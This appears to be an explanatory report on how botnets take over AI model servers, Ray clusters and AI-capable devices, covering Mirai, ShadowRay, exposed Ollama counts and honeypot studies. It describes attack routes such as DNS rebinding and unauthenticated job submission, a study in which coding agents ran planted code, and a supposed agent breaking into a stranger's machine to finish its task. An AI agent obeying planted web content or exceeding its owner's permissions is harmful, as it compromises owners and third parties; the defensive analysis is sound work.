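# Securing Internet-Connected AI Systems Against Botnets and Malware

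## What is a botnet, and why would anyone want an AI system in one?

A botnet is a group of compromised machines that one operator controls over the internet. The word combines "robot" and "network", according to *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST. Criminals have long used botnets to send spam, steal passwords and knock websites offline. Botnets once consisted mostly of home computers. They later came to include routers and security cameras, and now include servers that run AI models. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes PoeLLM, a botnet that mostly infected servers running AI tools. An intruder who controls such a server gets powerful processors, a fast connection and often passwords for other services.

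Malware is software that acts on a computer against the interests of its owner. A bot is a machine that malware has made part of a botnet, though usage varies. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012), a guide for internet providers, uses "bot" for the program that the attacker installs. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, uses it for the infected device, which makes counting easier because each infected device is one bot. The attacker sends orders to the bots through a channel called command and control (C2).

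A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Some botnets grow this way, but an operator can also infect every machine from one central server. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unusable by flooding it or exhausting its resources, and it is "distributed" when many machines take part. Cryptojacking means using someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Mining is computation that earns coins, which the intruder keeps while the owner pays for the electricity. The only sign a user might notice is a slower machine, according to the Center for Internet Security's glossary, *Terms & Definitions*. A slowdown is weak evidence of cryptojacking on an AI server whose processors are already busy all day.

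### The life of a botnet

Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016, is useful to study because one of its creators published the source code. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, the creators ran a business selling Minecraft server operators protection against denial-of-service attacks, and they built Mirai to launch such attacks. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the botnet for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), using recorded internet traffic, decoy devices, malware samples and logs from victims.

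A botnet starts by finding targets. Each Mirai bot sent short probes to internet addresses picked almost at random, looking for devices that answered on Telnet, an old protocol for logging in to a machine remotely. Any exposed service, meaning one reachable from the public internet, can receive such probes, whether or not it has a password.

To get into a device that answered, the bot tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, drawn at random from a built-in list of 62. Many were factory settings for particular cameras, video recorders, routers and printers, and they worked because the owners had never changed them. Livingood and colleagues also list unpatched software, malicious websites and tricking the user as ways in.

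A separate program, the loader, installed the malware. The bot sent the victim's address and working login to a report server. The loader then logged in, identified the type of system and downloaded a version of the malware built for its processor. Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, calls Mirai both a worm, because it replicates, and a botnet, because central servers direct it. The 2017 study, which Bursztein co-authored, calls it "worm-like". "Worm-like" fits better, because the bots found the victims but the operator's loader infected them.

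Persistence is the ability of malware to survive a restart, and Mirai had none. It deleted its own file once it was running, so restarting the device removed it. However, the device still had the same factory password, so the next bot that probed it could infect it again. While Mirai was running, it shut down login services to keep other attackers out and killed rival malware. Other malware is much harder to remove. Livingood and colleagues warned that in some cases even wiping the disk and reinstalling everything would not be enough.

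Next, the bots need orders. If they all contact one server, defenders who find that server can shut it down and leave the bots idle. Early botnets that took orders over internet chat channels were often shut down this way. Operators moved to encrypted traffic, ordinary web connections and peer-to-peer designs, in which the bots pass orders among themselves. In September 2016, Mirai's operators made a simpler change by replacing a fixed IP address with a domain name, which they could point at a new server whenever they lost the old one.

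PoeLLM uses an odder version of the same trick. The malware finds its servers by reading a poem on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Four words in the poem identify the servers, and the operators had changed those words 11 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. Many legitimate servers contact GitHub every day, so a defender cannot block the site without breaking other things.

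The operator then puts the bots to use. From late September 2016 to the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 Mirai attacks on 5,046 targets, notably game servers. About a third of the attacks flooded the target's connection with traffic. Most of the others used up the target's capacity to track open connections, or sent it requests like those of real users. Mirai's bots only carried out denial-of-service attacks, but bots can also send spam, record keystrokes, host illegal content or fake clicks on advertisements.

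Each Mirai bot kept scanning for new devices to infect while it waited for commands, so every new bot sped up the search. In the outbreak's early hours, the number of infected devices doubled about every 75 minutes, and within 20 hours it had reached roughly 64,500.

### How large Mirai became

The machines in a botnet are hard to count. Antonakakis and colleagues used a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses whose incoming traffic the network operator Merit records. They could easily recognise Mirai's probes because a number that is normally random always matched the destination address. Over the seven months, these probes came from 55.4 million addresses. That figure is a poor measure of the botnet's size, since home devices change address often and one camera can be counted many times. The researchers instead counted the machines that were scanning at the start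 of each hour.

By this measure, Mirai held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, peaked briefly at about 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017.

In the study's timeline, factory passwords account for a steady 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices. The botnet roughly doubled, to 600,000, after 26 November, when a variant began to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers. It shrank again after the internet provider Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. Passwords alone therefore don't explain the 600,000 figure, although it is often attributed to them, including in Bursztein's account.

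Individual Mirai bots were weak. Most scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, which understates how much they could send but is still thousands of times slower than some worms of the early 2000s. But Mirai had so many bots that in September 2016 it hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average attack on that site. In October it disrupted Dyn, a company that many large websites relied on to be reachable.

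The release of Mirai's source code on 30 September 2016 let anyone run their own Mirai botnet, and many people did. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate sets of control servers. Mirai's descendants are still active ten years later. In March 2026, the US Justice Department announced it had taken down the control servers of two of them, Aisuru and Kimwolf. Nokia's network security team, which took part in that operation, reported that Kimwolf has since split into more than 20 competing botnets, according to Censys. Over the same period, the number of devices sending attack traffic on a given day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

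Botnets descended from Mirai no longer target only home devices. Lefton (2026), in *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform*, reported that decoy systems run by the security company Akamai recorded a Mirai-based botnet trying to enter n8n servers in January 2026. An n8n server links databases, cloud services and other software into automatic workflows, so it tends to store the login credentials for all of them. The decoy records cannot show how many real servers the attackers got into.

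### What an AI system has to offer

An attacker gets something different from each of four kinds of AI system. A model server is a program, such as Ollama or vLLM, that runs an AI model and answers requests over a network, and large operators join many machines into a cluster. Devices such as robots and cameras may run AI models on board or rely on a remote one. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out tasks. The fourth kind, an account on a commercial model, is a customer's right to send requests to a company's model, usually proved with a secret key.

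| | Processing power | Bandwidth and a trusted network address | Stored credentials | The model's own output | Permission to act through tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model servers and clusters** | High; often graphics processors | High; a data-centre connection | Often, including keys to commercial models | Yes, from any model on the server | Only where the operator has connected tools |
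| **Devices** | Usually low | Low for one device, large for many; often a household address | Few; for example, a Wi-Fi password | Little | Cameras, microphones, sometimes motors |
| **Agents** | That of the machine underneath | That of the machine underneath, often inside a company network | Often the user's own logins | Yes, at the user's expense | Yes; the main attraction |
| **Accounts on commercial models** | None to run other programs on | None, though requests appear to come from a real customer | The account key itself | Yes; the main attraction | Only those attached to the account |

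Processing power is the easiest resource to turn into money. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2019), part of a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists cryptocurrency mining first among its examples, and PoeLLM is a mining botnet. Mining uses a server for computation, which is its normal purpose, and MITRE says preventive controls do not easily stop abuse that relies on a system's normal features.

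A victim's internet address can be worth as much to an attacker as the bandwidth used to flood a target. Many websites block addresses with a record of abuse but let in traffic from an ordinary home or business. Attackers therefore sell the use of a victim's connection to services that relay other people's traffic, which MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) calls proxyjacking in its entry on bandwidth. They also use the connection to scan for more victims. If traffic sent through the connection is illegal, the victim's address appears in the records.

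Attackers can use stolen credentials to reach further systems. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers exploiting LiteLLM, a gateway through which an organisation's programs reach several AI models. The attackers harvested credentials and also mined cryptocurrency, so they can profit from one break-in in two ways. A gateway is a good place to look for keys because it sends them to model providers on behalf of all the programs that use it.

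Large models are expensive to run, so their output has value. An attacker who gains access to a company's account can use it or resell access, while the company gets the bill. This is called model hijacking, or LLMjacking, and the cloud services entry in MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) now lists it as a technique. It needs no malware on the victim's machines, so a hijacked account is not strictly a bot.

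Agents, by contrast, are attractive because their owners have already given them permission to act. An agent with a command line can download and run a program, which is most of what installing a bot requires. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that the strongest motive for attacking agents in bulk is to run code on many machines at once. An attacker could then demand ransoms on many networks, mine cryptocurrency or launch distributed denial-of-service attacks. In their experiments, popular coding and personal assistants ran code that the researchers had planted. The botnet itself is an extrapolation from those results, though not a large one.

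The number of machines is therefore a poor way to compare botnets. PoeLLM's 3,400 servers equal between one and two per cent of Mirai's steady population of infected devices. Mirai's cameras were well suited to flooding websites from thousands of scattered addresses, but they were close to useless for mining, where a few thousand servers would be more useful.

### Takeover, tool or rogue

The words "AI" and "botnet" appear together in headlines about three quite different situations. One is a takeover, in which an outsider gains control of someone else's AI system, and PoeLLM is an example. Owners who secure their AI systems against botnets are trying to prevent takeovers.

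Criminals may also use AI to build or run a botnet. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet built around an AI agent, which its operators control through the messaging service Telegram. It breaks into machines where Docker, a common system for packaging and running software, is left open to commands from the internet. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026, covers an AI-assisted program for controlling a botnet. The victim does not need to own any AI in either case.

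Finally, an AI system can attack others without an outsider hijacking it. For instance, an agent might break into a stranger's computer because that looks like a way to finish the task its owner set. Better passwords on the agent's server would not prevent this, because the fault lies in how its developer trained it or in what its owner told and allowed it to do.

The cases differ in who gives the orders and whose system receives them. If an attacker writes a web page that makes an agent install a bot on its owner's laptop, that is a takeover, even though the agent typed every command and may appear to have gone wrong by itself. The cases can also overlap. If CARBONATO's operators reach a Docker server that happens to run a language model, they are using AI as a tool, and the server's owner has also lost an AI system to a botnet.

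## How are AI servers and computing clusters taken over?

The best-documented takeovers involve software that its developers meant for one machine or a private network. Someone makes it reachable from the internet, often without realising, and an attacker then uses it much as the owner would. Attackers also exploit programming errors in AI software, and one error let them reach machines that were never on the public internet.

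### How a private service becomes public

Every program that accepts network connections listens on an address. A program listening on 127.0.0.1, known as localhost, accepts connections only from the same machine. A program listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network the machine is attached to, including the internet if the machine is a cloud server without a firewall.

*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that Ollama by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on (localhost), but changing one setting opens it to everyone. People change the setting for ordinary reasons, such as to use a desktop computer's model from a laptop. Ollama ships without authentication, so it does not check who is connecting, and its maintainers do not plan to add such a check, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances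 Exposed* (2026). Anyone who finds an open server can list its models, run them and sometimes copy ones that the owner trained privately. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the newsletter insecurestack, describes how a stranger can also delete models.

Ollama requires no password by default, but it also doesn't accept outside connections by default. A server becomes public when someone opens it to outside connections without adding access control. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) conflate the two defaults when they write in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* that Ollama's default configuration makes it publicly accessible.

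Many owners probably don't know that their services are exposed to the internet. An encryption certificate names the machine it belongs to, and Hou and colleagues found exposed services whose certificates name "localhost". They take this as a sign that the owners expected only local users.

An attacker who can reach an Ollama server still needs a flaw in Ollama, such as CVE-2024-37032, to run programs on the machine. (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws.) Other AI software is designed to run code that users submit. Jupyter Notebook executes Python that a user types into a web page, and Ray runs a user's program across a whole cluster. Anyone who can reach one of these without a password already has remote code execution and doesn't need a flaw. ComfyUI, a tool for building image-generation workflows, can be just as dangerous when its owner has installed an add-on that evaluates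 code. Hou and colleagues print the job history of one exposed ComfyUI server, which includes code meant to give an outsider a remote command line. The same record contains an error message, so that attempt may have failed.

### How many servers are exposed

Hou and colleagues looked for 15 popular programs used to deploy language models. They searched FOFA, a search engine that indexes internet-connected machines and services, for features that identify each program from outside, such as its web page title or usual port (the numbered channel where it accepts connections). By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 matching services, almost half of which (155,423) were Ollama. The United States had 111,728 of the services and China had 56,593. More than 40 per cent of the total used unencrypted connections.

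These are counts of services, and a service is not always a separate machine. Under one web domain, 6,206 listings led to two internet addresses.

The researchers next sent requests to the services to see which would answer without a password. Of the Ollama listings, 22,831 (14.69 per cent) gave a meaningful reply. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported 80 per cent, based on 309 replies in a sample of 384, but that figure is out of date. The published version counts the same 309 replies out of a sample of 877, or 35 per cent. It then excludes more than half of them as generic text with no information, which leaves 15 per cent.

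Most of the meaningful replies revealed little. About 22,500 servers returned their version number, while only 299 generated text on request. The figure of 299 may be too low, because a request fails even on an open server if it names a model the server doesn't have.

SentinelLABS and Censys tracked only Ollama, but for much longer. Over 293 days, their scans recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Most were visible only briefly, and 36 per cent appeared exactly once. A core of about 23,000 hosts, each seen more than 100 times, produced 76 per cent of all observations. This core matters most to attackers, who gain little from installing anything on a server that soon disappears. More than half of the short-lived hosts were on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home broadband, so some may be the same machines counted again under new addresses, as happened with Mirai.

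The study's most quoted finding is that 48 per cent of the hosts advertise tool use. In Ollama, this label describes the model and means the model can write a request for a tool. A separate program has to carry out the request, and a scan of the model server cannot show whether one is connected. The label is therefore weaker evidence than SentinelLABS suggests. It reads the label as a sign that the systems can execute code and reach other software, and ranks this as the most severe risk it found.

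Published counts of exposed Ollama servers differ by a factor of almost 300. The lowest is about 1,100, which Cisco found in 2025 using the search engine Shodan. The highest is more than 300,000, a figure from the security company Cyera that ThaiCERT repeated in its warning *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites two more counts, one from Shodan and one from a year-long study by Xu and colleagues.

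| Who counted | Ollama servers | How |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2025 | About 1,100 | Shodan search |
| LeakIX, February 2026 | 12,269 | Own scanner; only servers without authentication |
| Shodan, 2026, quoted by Elzer and colleagues | Nearly 20,000 | Servers that Shodan labels as Ollama |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026, quoted by Elzer and colleagues | 152,137 | Running total over 362 days |
| Hou and colleagues, April 2025 | 155,423 listed, of which 22,831 gave a meaningful reply | FOFA listing, followed by direct requests |
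| SentinelLABS and Censys | 175,108, with a core of about 23,000 | Running total over 293 days |
| Cyera, May 2026, quoted by ThaiCERT | Over 300,000 | Servers that Cyera described as exposed |

Much of the variation in server counts comes from the period they cover. A snapshot counts only the servers online at that moment, while a running total also includes those that have since gone offline.

The port matters almost as much. A search restricted to Ollama's usual port would have found only about 32,000 of the Ollama services that Hou and colleagues listed, or about a fifth. An ordinary owner has little reason to change the port. Some of the other 123,000 may be decoys, or servers that had gone offline before the researchers contacted them.

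Counts also depend on what "open" means. A port that answers shows only that some program is running there. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) looked for AI tools on home routers and similar equipment. It applies a stricter test than most counts do, treating an answering port as a candidate and then confirming it with further checks.

Excluding listings that never responded and hosts that were online only intermittently, most counts of open Ollama servers are roughly similar, at 12,269, nearly 20,000, 22,831 and about 23,000. Although the counts come from different dates and methods, they suggest that between 10,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers are open to strangers at any one time. This is far below the headline figures but several times the size of PoeLLM.

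### What reaches an exposed server

Counting exposed servers doesn't show whether anyone attacks them, so Elzer and colleagues built Ollure, a honeypot, or decoy system, that imitates an Ollama server. They ran four copies from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. Ollure sent prepared answers instead of running a real model, and added delays to make them believable, such as 52 to 54 seconds when a visitor switched to a model that wasn't already loaded. The more elaborate version could also do simple sums and repeat a word on request.

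In 84 days, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses, or nearly 900 requests per decoy per day. Almost four-fifths were only queries about the server's version or which models it had. Another fifth were prompts to the model. Most of these prompts were simple sums or instructions to repeat something, so they were probably tests of whether a real model was answering. Only 19 prompts were requests for harmful material, such as drug recipes.

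Few visitors seem to have come across the decoys by chance. Only 1,072 of the addresses requested the server's front page, where a general scanner would normally start. Elzer and colleagues suggest that some of the others already knew what was there from a search engine such as Shodan. If so, attackers use the same indexes that researchers use to count exposed servers.

A much smaller group of requests tried to change the decoy servers. The decoys logged 3,832 attempts to make them download a model, from only 45 addresses. More than half named a model that doesn't exist, which tests whether the server accepts such instructions from strangers. About 500 asked for "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse requests. In 55 cases, the request gave the location of a sensitive file, such as one holding cloud passwords, instead of a model name.

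The attempts to run code or install a cryptocurrency miner came through the function for creating new models. Elzer and colleagues do not give a separate count for these attempts, but that function received only 121 requests, from 16 addresses, so they made up at most one request in 2,400. Some may not have been serious attacks. One visitor worked through a long series of known Ollama flaws and included CVE numbers that don't exist or that belong to other software, which looks more like an untested script than an experienced intruder.

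This should give an owner little comfort, because one successful request is enough to compromise a server, and at nearly 900 requests a day even a rare kind will arrive eventually. Ollure probably also missed some attacks, since visitors who noticed that its answers were prepared had no reason to continue. However, not all of the probing was hostile, because the total includes visits from companies such as Shodan and Censys, which scan the whole internet as a business.

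The best evidence of what intruders do after getting in comes from real clusters running Ray, since a decoy that cannot run code cannot capture this behavior.

### ShadowRay

Ray is open-source software that splits a large computation across a cluster of machines. The company Anyscale develops it, and AI developers use it to train and run models. A user submits a program, called a job, and Ray's scheduler assigns it to machines. The interface for submitting jobs did not require a password, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster. This flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022.

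Researchers at the security company Oligo have described two campaigns that exploited this flaw. They reported the first, ShadowRay, in March 2024, but it had been under way since late 2023. The attackers compromised thousands of Ray servers, mined cryptocurrency on them, and stole passwords and data from running AI jobs. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign, by a different group, in *ShadowRay 2.0*. They noticed it in early November 2025, but it may have been running since September 2024.

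The second group looked for victims by sending a small test job to Ray servers across the internet. Any server that ran the job contacted an address the attackers were watching, so they knew at once which servers would run a stranger's code. They then submitted their real jobs. When a job failed, they found the reason in Ray's logs, corrected the job and tried again.

A large cluster can contain thousands of machines, but the attackers did not have to break into each one. Their job used Ray's normal functions to list the working machines and schedule the malware to run on all of them.

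Unlike Mirai, the ShadowRay 2.0 malware could survive a restart. The attackers added their own login keys and installed the malware as a system service. They also set up a task that checked GitLab, a site similar to GitHub, every 15 minutes and fetched the newest version of the malware. The attackers could update the whole botnet within hours by editing a file on GitLab.

The attackers also tried to stay unnoticed. The malware counted a cluster's processors and used about 60 per cent of them, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. It ran under names that resemble ordinary parts of Linux. On one cluster, the miner was using 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle. The attackers were not always this restrained, and Lumelsky and Elbaz saw several clusters with their processors running at 99 or 100 per cent.

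The attackers' main purpose was to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. They preferred clusters with Nvidia A100 processors, and they shut down miners that rival groups had installed earlier. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The group also took database passwords. On one server, they could access 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets from several years of a company's work.

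Oligo calls the result a multi-purpose botnet because the attackers also installed a denial-of-service tool, which uses up a target's capacity for open connections. They aimed it at working websites, on a port that mining pools often use, so they may have been attacking competitors. The evidence for these attacks is thinner than for the mining, because Lumelsky and Elbaz show the tool and the command to use it but don't report how large any attack was or whether it worked.

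Oligo also describes the botnet as self-propagating, which is only partly right. Infected clusters did send test jobs to other Ray servers, but in Oligo's own step-by-step account, the attackers deliver the full malware after a new victim has answered the test. Mirai's bots and loader divided the work in the same way. Leftover comments in the code suggest that the attackers used a language model to write much of it.

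Removing the attackers' code from the sites that hosted it achieved little. GitLab deleted their account on 5 November 2025, after a report from Oligo, but by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and they opened another within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz suspect that the recovery was automatic.

The number of victims is unknown. Oligo's scans found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet (230,000 in the introduction to its article), up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Oligo said that "a portion" of these were vulnerable or already compromised and that some were honeypots, but several news reports described all of them as compromised. Even the number of exposed servers is uncertain. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues found only 365 services when they searched for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that makes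 models available to users.

### The dispute over unsafe defaults

Ray's maintainers do not accept that CVE-2023-48022 is a flaw. Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, and its documentation says to use it only in a tightly controlled network. They write in their guidance, "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." On this view, the fault lies with whoever exposes Ray to the open internet. After the first campaign, the maintainers published instructions, and Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from outside.

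This position is coherent. A cluster that outsiders cannot reach is not at risk from CVE-2023-48022, and many companies run Ray behind a firewall.

Critics reply that a design should be judged by how people predictably use it, and that if thousands of users make the same mistake, the design encouraged it. Lumelsky and Elbaz add that because the maintainers dispute the flaw, there is no corrected version to install, so an owner who applies every update can still be running software that accepts commands from strangers. Oligo has an interest in the argument because it sells a product that detects these attacks, but its point about updates is correct.

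Ollama has prompted the same disagreement. Its public documentation lists deleting a model among the things a request can do, with no mention of a password. Yet insecurestack notes that Tenable, which makes software for finding security weaknesses, gives open access to Ollama the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Ollama's default is safer than it sounds, since someone has to open the server deliberately, but doing so removes all the protection Ollama offers.

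Measurements by Hou and colleagues support the critics. Open WebUI is a chat website that people often install in front of Ollama, so the two share many users. Of 37,242 Open WebUI services, 7 (0.02 per cent) answered requests from a stranger, compared with 14.69 per cent for Ollama. The comparison is imperfect because Open WebUI is a website for people and Ollama takes requests from programs, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to careless owners.

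A later flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, weakened the maintainers' case further because attackers could use it against machines that were not exposed to the internet. Attackers can target developers who run Ray on their own computers and who simply open a malicious web page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement.

Browsers normally stop a web page from controlling services that belong to a different site. The attack bypasses this protection through DNS rebinding. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's web server, which delivers the page. The attacker then redirects the name to the developer's machine. The browser now treats Ray as part of the same site as the page, so the page can submit jobs to it. Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking for the word "Mozilla", which most browsers include when they identify themselves. That check failed for Firefox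 and Safari, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). The attacker can also reach other Ray servers on the developer's network.

The maintainers did fix this flaw, in Ray 2.52.0. The security advisory, listed in the OSV vulnerability database as *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), attributes it to a "longstanding decision" not to add authentication to Ray. A firewall offers little protection because the developer's browser is already behind it.

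The flaw's official severity score is 9.4 out of 10, which counts as critical, but the software company Red Hat rated it one step lower in *CVE-2025-62593* because the attack requires the user to visit a malicious page. On 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the advisory, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had until 20 August to install the fix or stop using Ray, as The Next Web reported in *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The listing does not show how many machines the attackers reached.

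### Flaws in other AI server software

Ray is one of several AI programs in that catalogue. In early September 2026 CISA added seven flaws at once, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). One was in LiteLLM, a gateway that stores keys for many commercial models. Others were in Kestra, which automates workflows, and Starlette, a web component that many AI servers are built on and that operators may well be running without knowing it.

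Some flaws expose information instead of giving an intruder control. One is "Bleeding Llama" (CVE-2026-7482), the flaw behind Cyera's warning about 300,000 servers. An attacker without a password can send Ollama a model file that lists the wrong size for its contents. Ollama then reads past the end of the file into other parts of the machine's memory, which may hold private data. Any login details in that data could help with a later break-in, though the leak itself does not make the server a bot.

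In the most recent case, The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (November 2026) reported that suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to break into a university's server through MONAI Label. Researchers use this program to mark up medical scans for training AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the developer has a fix. The hackers gained root access, which is full control of the server.

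CISA has since listed the MONAI Label flaw as exploited, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). No patch existed when the break-in became public, so a hospital or university that had installed every update was still vulnerable to the same attack.

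## Can robots, cameras and other devices that run AI be recruited?

Attackers recruited millions of devices into botnets in 2025 and 2026, mostly home routers, security cameras and TV streaming boxes. Few of these devices need AI to work. Researchers have shown that attackers could take over robots too, but the evidence comes from demonstrations rather than recorded infections.

### How attackers get into a device

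Attackers can still take over devices that have guessable passwords, as they did with Mirai. TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* names weak passwords and outdated firmware, the software built into a device, as the weaknesses that the Aisuru botnet exploited.

Firmware can stay vulnerable for many years. Evooo1Bot, a botnet active since July 2026, tries at least ten known flaws, the oldest from 2007 and the newest from 2025, according to a Fortinet analysis that ASCII.jp (2026) published in Japanese. Pogorelec (2026) reports that a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers still turned up in traffic that the security company Zscaler blocked, and that routers and cameras account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks. Some makers stop issuing updates for products that people still use, and many owners don't know that a camera needs updates at all.

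Good passwords and updates don't help when the malware is on the device before anyone buys it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, deliberately put a backdoor, or hidden means of control, into its own television boxes. More than 1.3 million of them became part of the XCPE botnet, and Videostrong sold access to criminals.

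Videostrong got the boxes through Google's certification tests by loading the malicious code only after a box's first startup, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). If an owner deleted the backdoor, it reinstalled itself at the next restart. The backdoor's operators could install apps silently, capture the screen and type as if they were the user.

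Advice to buy from well-known brands is sensible but incomplete. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the security startup Synthient found the same malware on boxes that Skyworth, a publicly traded company, sold under the MECOOL brand. A YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed MECOOL boxes in 2023.

An infected box can also put other devices in the home at risk. A home router normally blocks connections that start from outside, so a stranger cannot reach a television directly. But many cheap boxes contain software that relays strangers' traffic through the home connection. Krebs on Security describes how the operators of the Kimwolf botnet exploited a flaw in these relay services to reach other Android devices on the same home network, and quickly infected millions of boxes. The router doesn't block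 these connections because they come from inside the network, as in the browser attack on Ray.

Owners are unlikely to notice that a device is infected. ThaiCERT's *“BADBOX 2.0” Malware Found Pre-Installed in Android-Based IoT Devices* lists slowness, overheating and internet traffic from an idle device as warning signs, but a cheap streaming box may well be slow and hot without any malware.

Even a huge attack can require little bandwidth from each device. On 24 October 2025, the Aisuru botnet sent 15.72 terabits (15.72 million megabits) per second at a single target on Microsoft's cloud from more than 500,000 addresses, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Mitigates the Largest Cloud DDoS Attack Ever Recorded* (2025). Each address therefore sent no more than about 31 megabits per second on average, which is within the upload capacity of many home connections.

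### The largest device botnets of 2025 and 2026

The table below uses Cloudflare's estimate of Aisuru's size. Cloudflare is a company that protects websites from attacks. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* covers Kimwolf, and HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* covers BadBox 2.0. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes NetNut, also known as Popa.

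| Botnet | Main devices | Estimated size | Main uses | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aisuru** | Routers, cameras, video recorders, firewalls | 1 to 4 million | Denial-of-service attacks, relaying traffic | US authorities seized control servers in March 2026 |
| **Kimwolf** | Android television boxes, televisions, tablets | At least 1.8 million | Denial-of-service attacks, relaying traffic | Same operation; it has since split into smaller botnets |
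| **BadBox 2.0** | Television boxes, phones, tablets, projectors, car screens | 1 million to over 10 million | Advertising fraud, relaying traffic | Google and others partly disrupted it in 2025 |
| **NetNut** | Smart televisions, streaming boxes | At least 2 million | Relaying traffic | Google and the FBI disrupted it in July 2026 |
| **XCPE** | Android television boxes | Over 1.3 million | Advertising fraud, relaying traffic | Google and partners dismantled it in October 2026 |

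All the botnet sizes are rough estimates. The US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* counts just over three million infected devices in March 2026 across Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. That total is hard to reconcile with the upper estimate for Aisuru alone. Aisuru may have shrunk in the meantime, or the estimate may have been too high. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* reports an industry count of 13.5 million devices for the largest botnet of early 2026, roughly four times the Justice Department's total for all four botnets.

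BadBox 2.0 has the widest range. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), HUMAN Security found more than a million infected devices, over a third of them in Brazil, where cheap Android devices are popular. ThreatLocker's *Google lawsuit targets operators of ‘BADBOX 2.0’ in major botnet disruption* reports that Google put the number at more than 10 million in a lawsuit filed in July 2025.

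Adding up the rows would count some devices twice. Google found NetNut components made for BadBox 2.0, and XCPE boxes downloaded relay software from several companies, including NetNut. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in January 2026, Kimwolf's controllers shared a screenshot suggesting they had broken into BadBox 2.0's control panel. The FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind BadBox 2.0 at the time.

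Aisuru and Kimwolf produced the largest attacks. *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one lasted 35 seconds and peaked at a record 31.4 Tbps, about 50 times the size of the Mirai attack on Brian Krebs's website. An attack of 0.1 Tbps can knock most unprotected data centres offline, according to Cloudflare's report on the first half of 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). Some news reports confuse the November record with a December 2025 campaign, but CyberInsider separates the two and puts the December peak at 24 Tbps.

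Counts of attacks disagree even more than counts of devices. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Kimwolf issued an estimated 1.7 billion attack commands in three days in November 2025. US court documents put its total at more than 25,000. The two figures probably measure different things. If an observer counts every copy of a command sent to 1.8 million bots, fewer than a thousand commands would produce a count of 1.7 billion. In that case, the court figure is the better guide to how many attacks Kimwolf launched.

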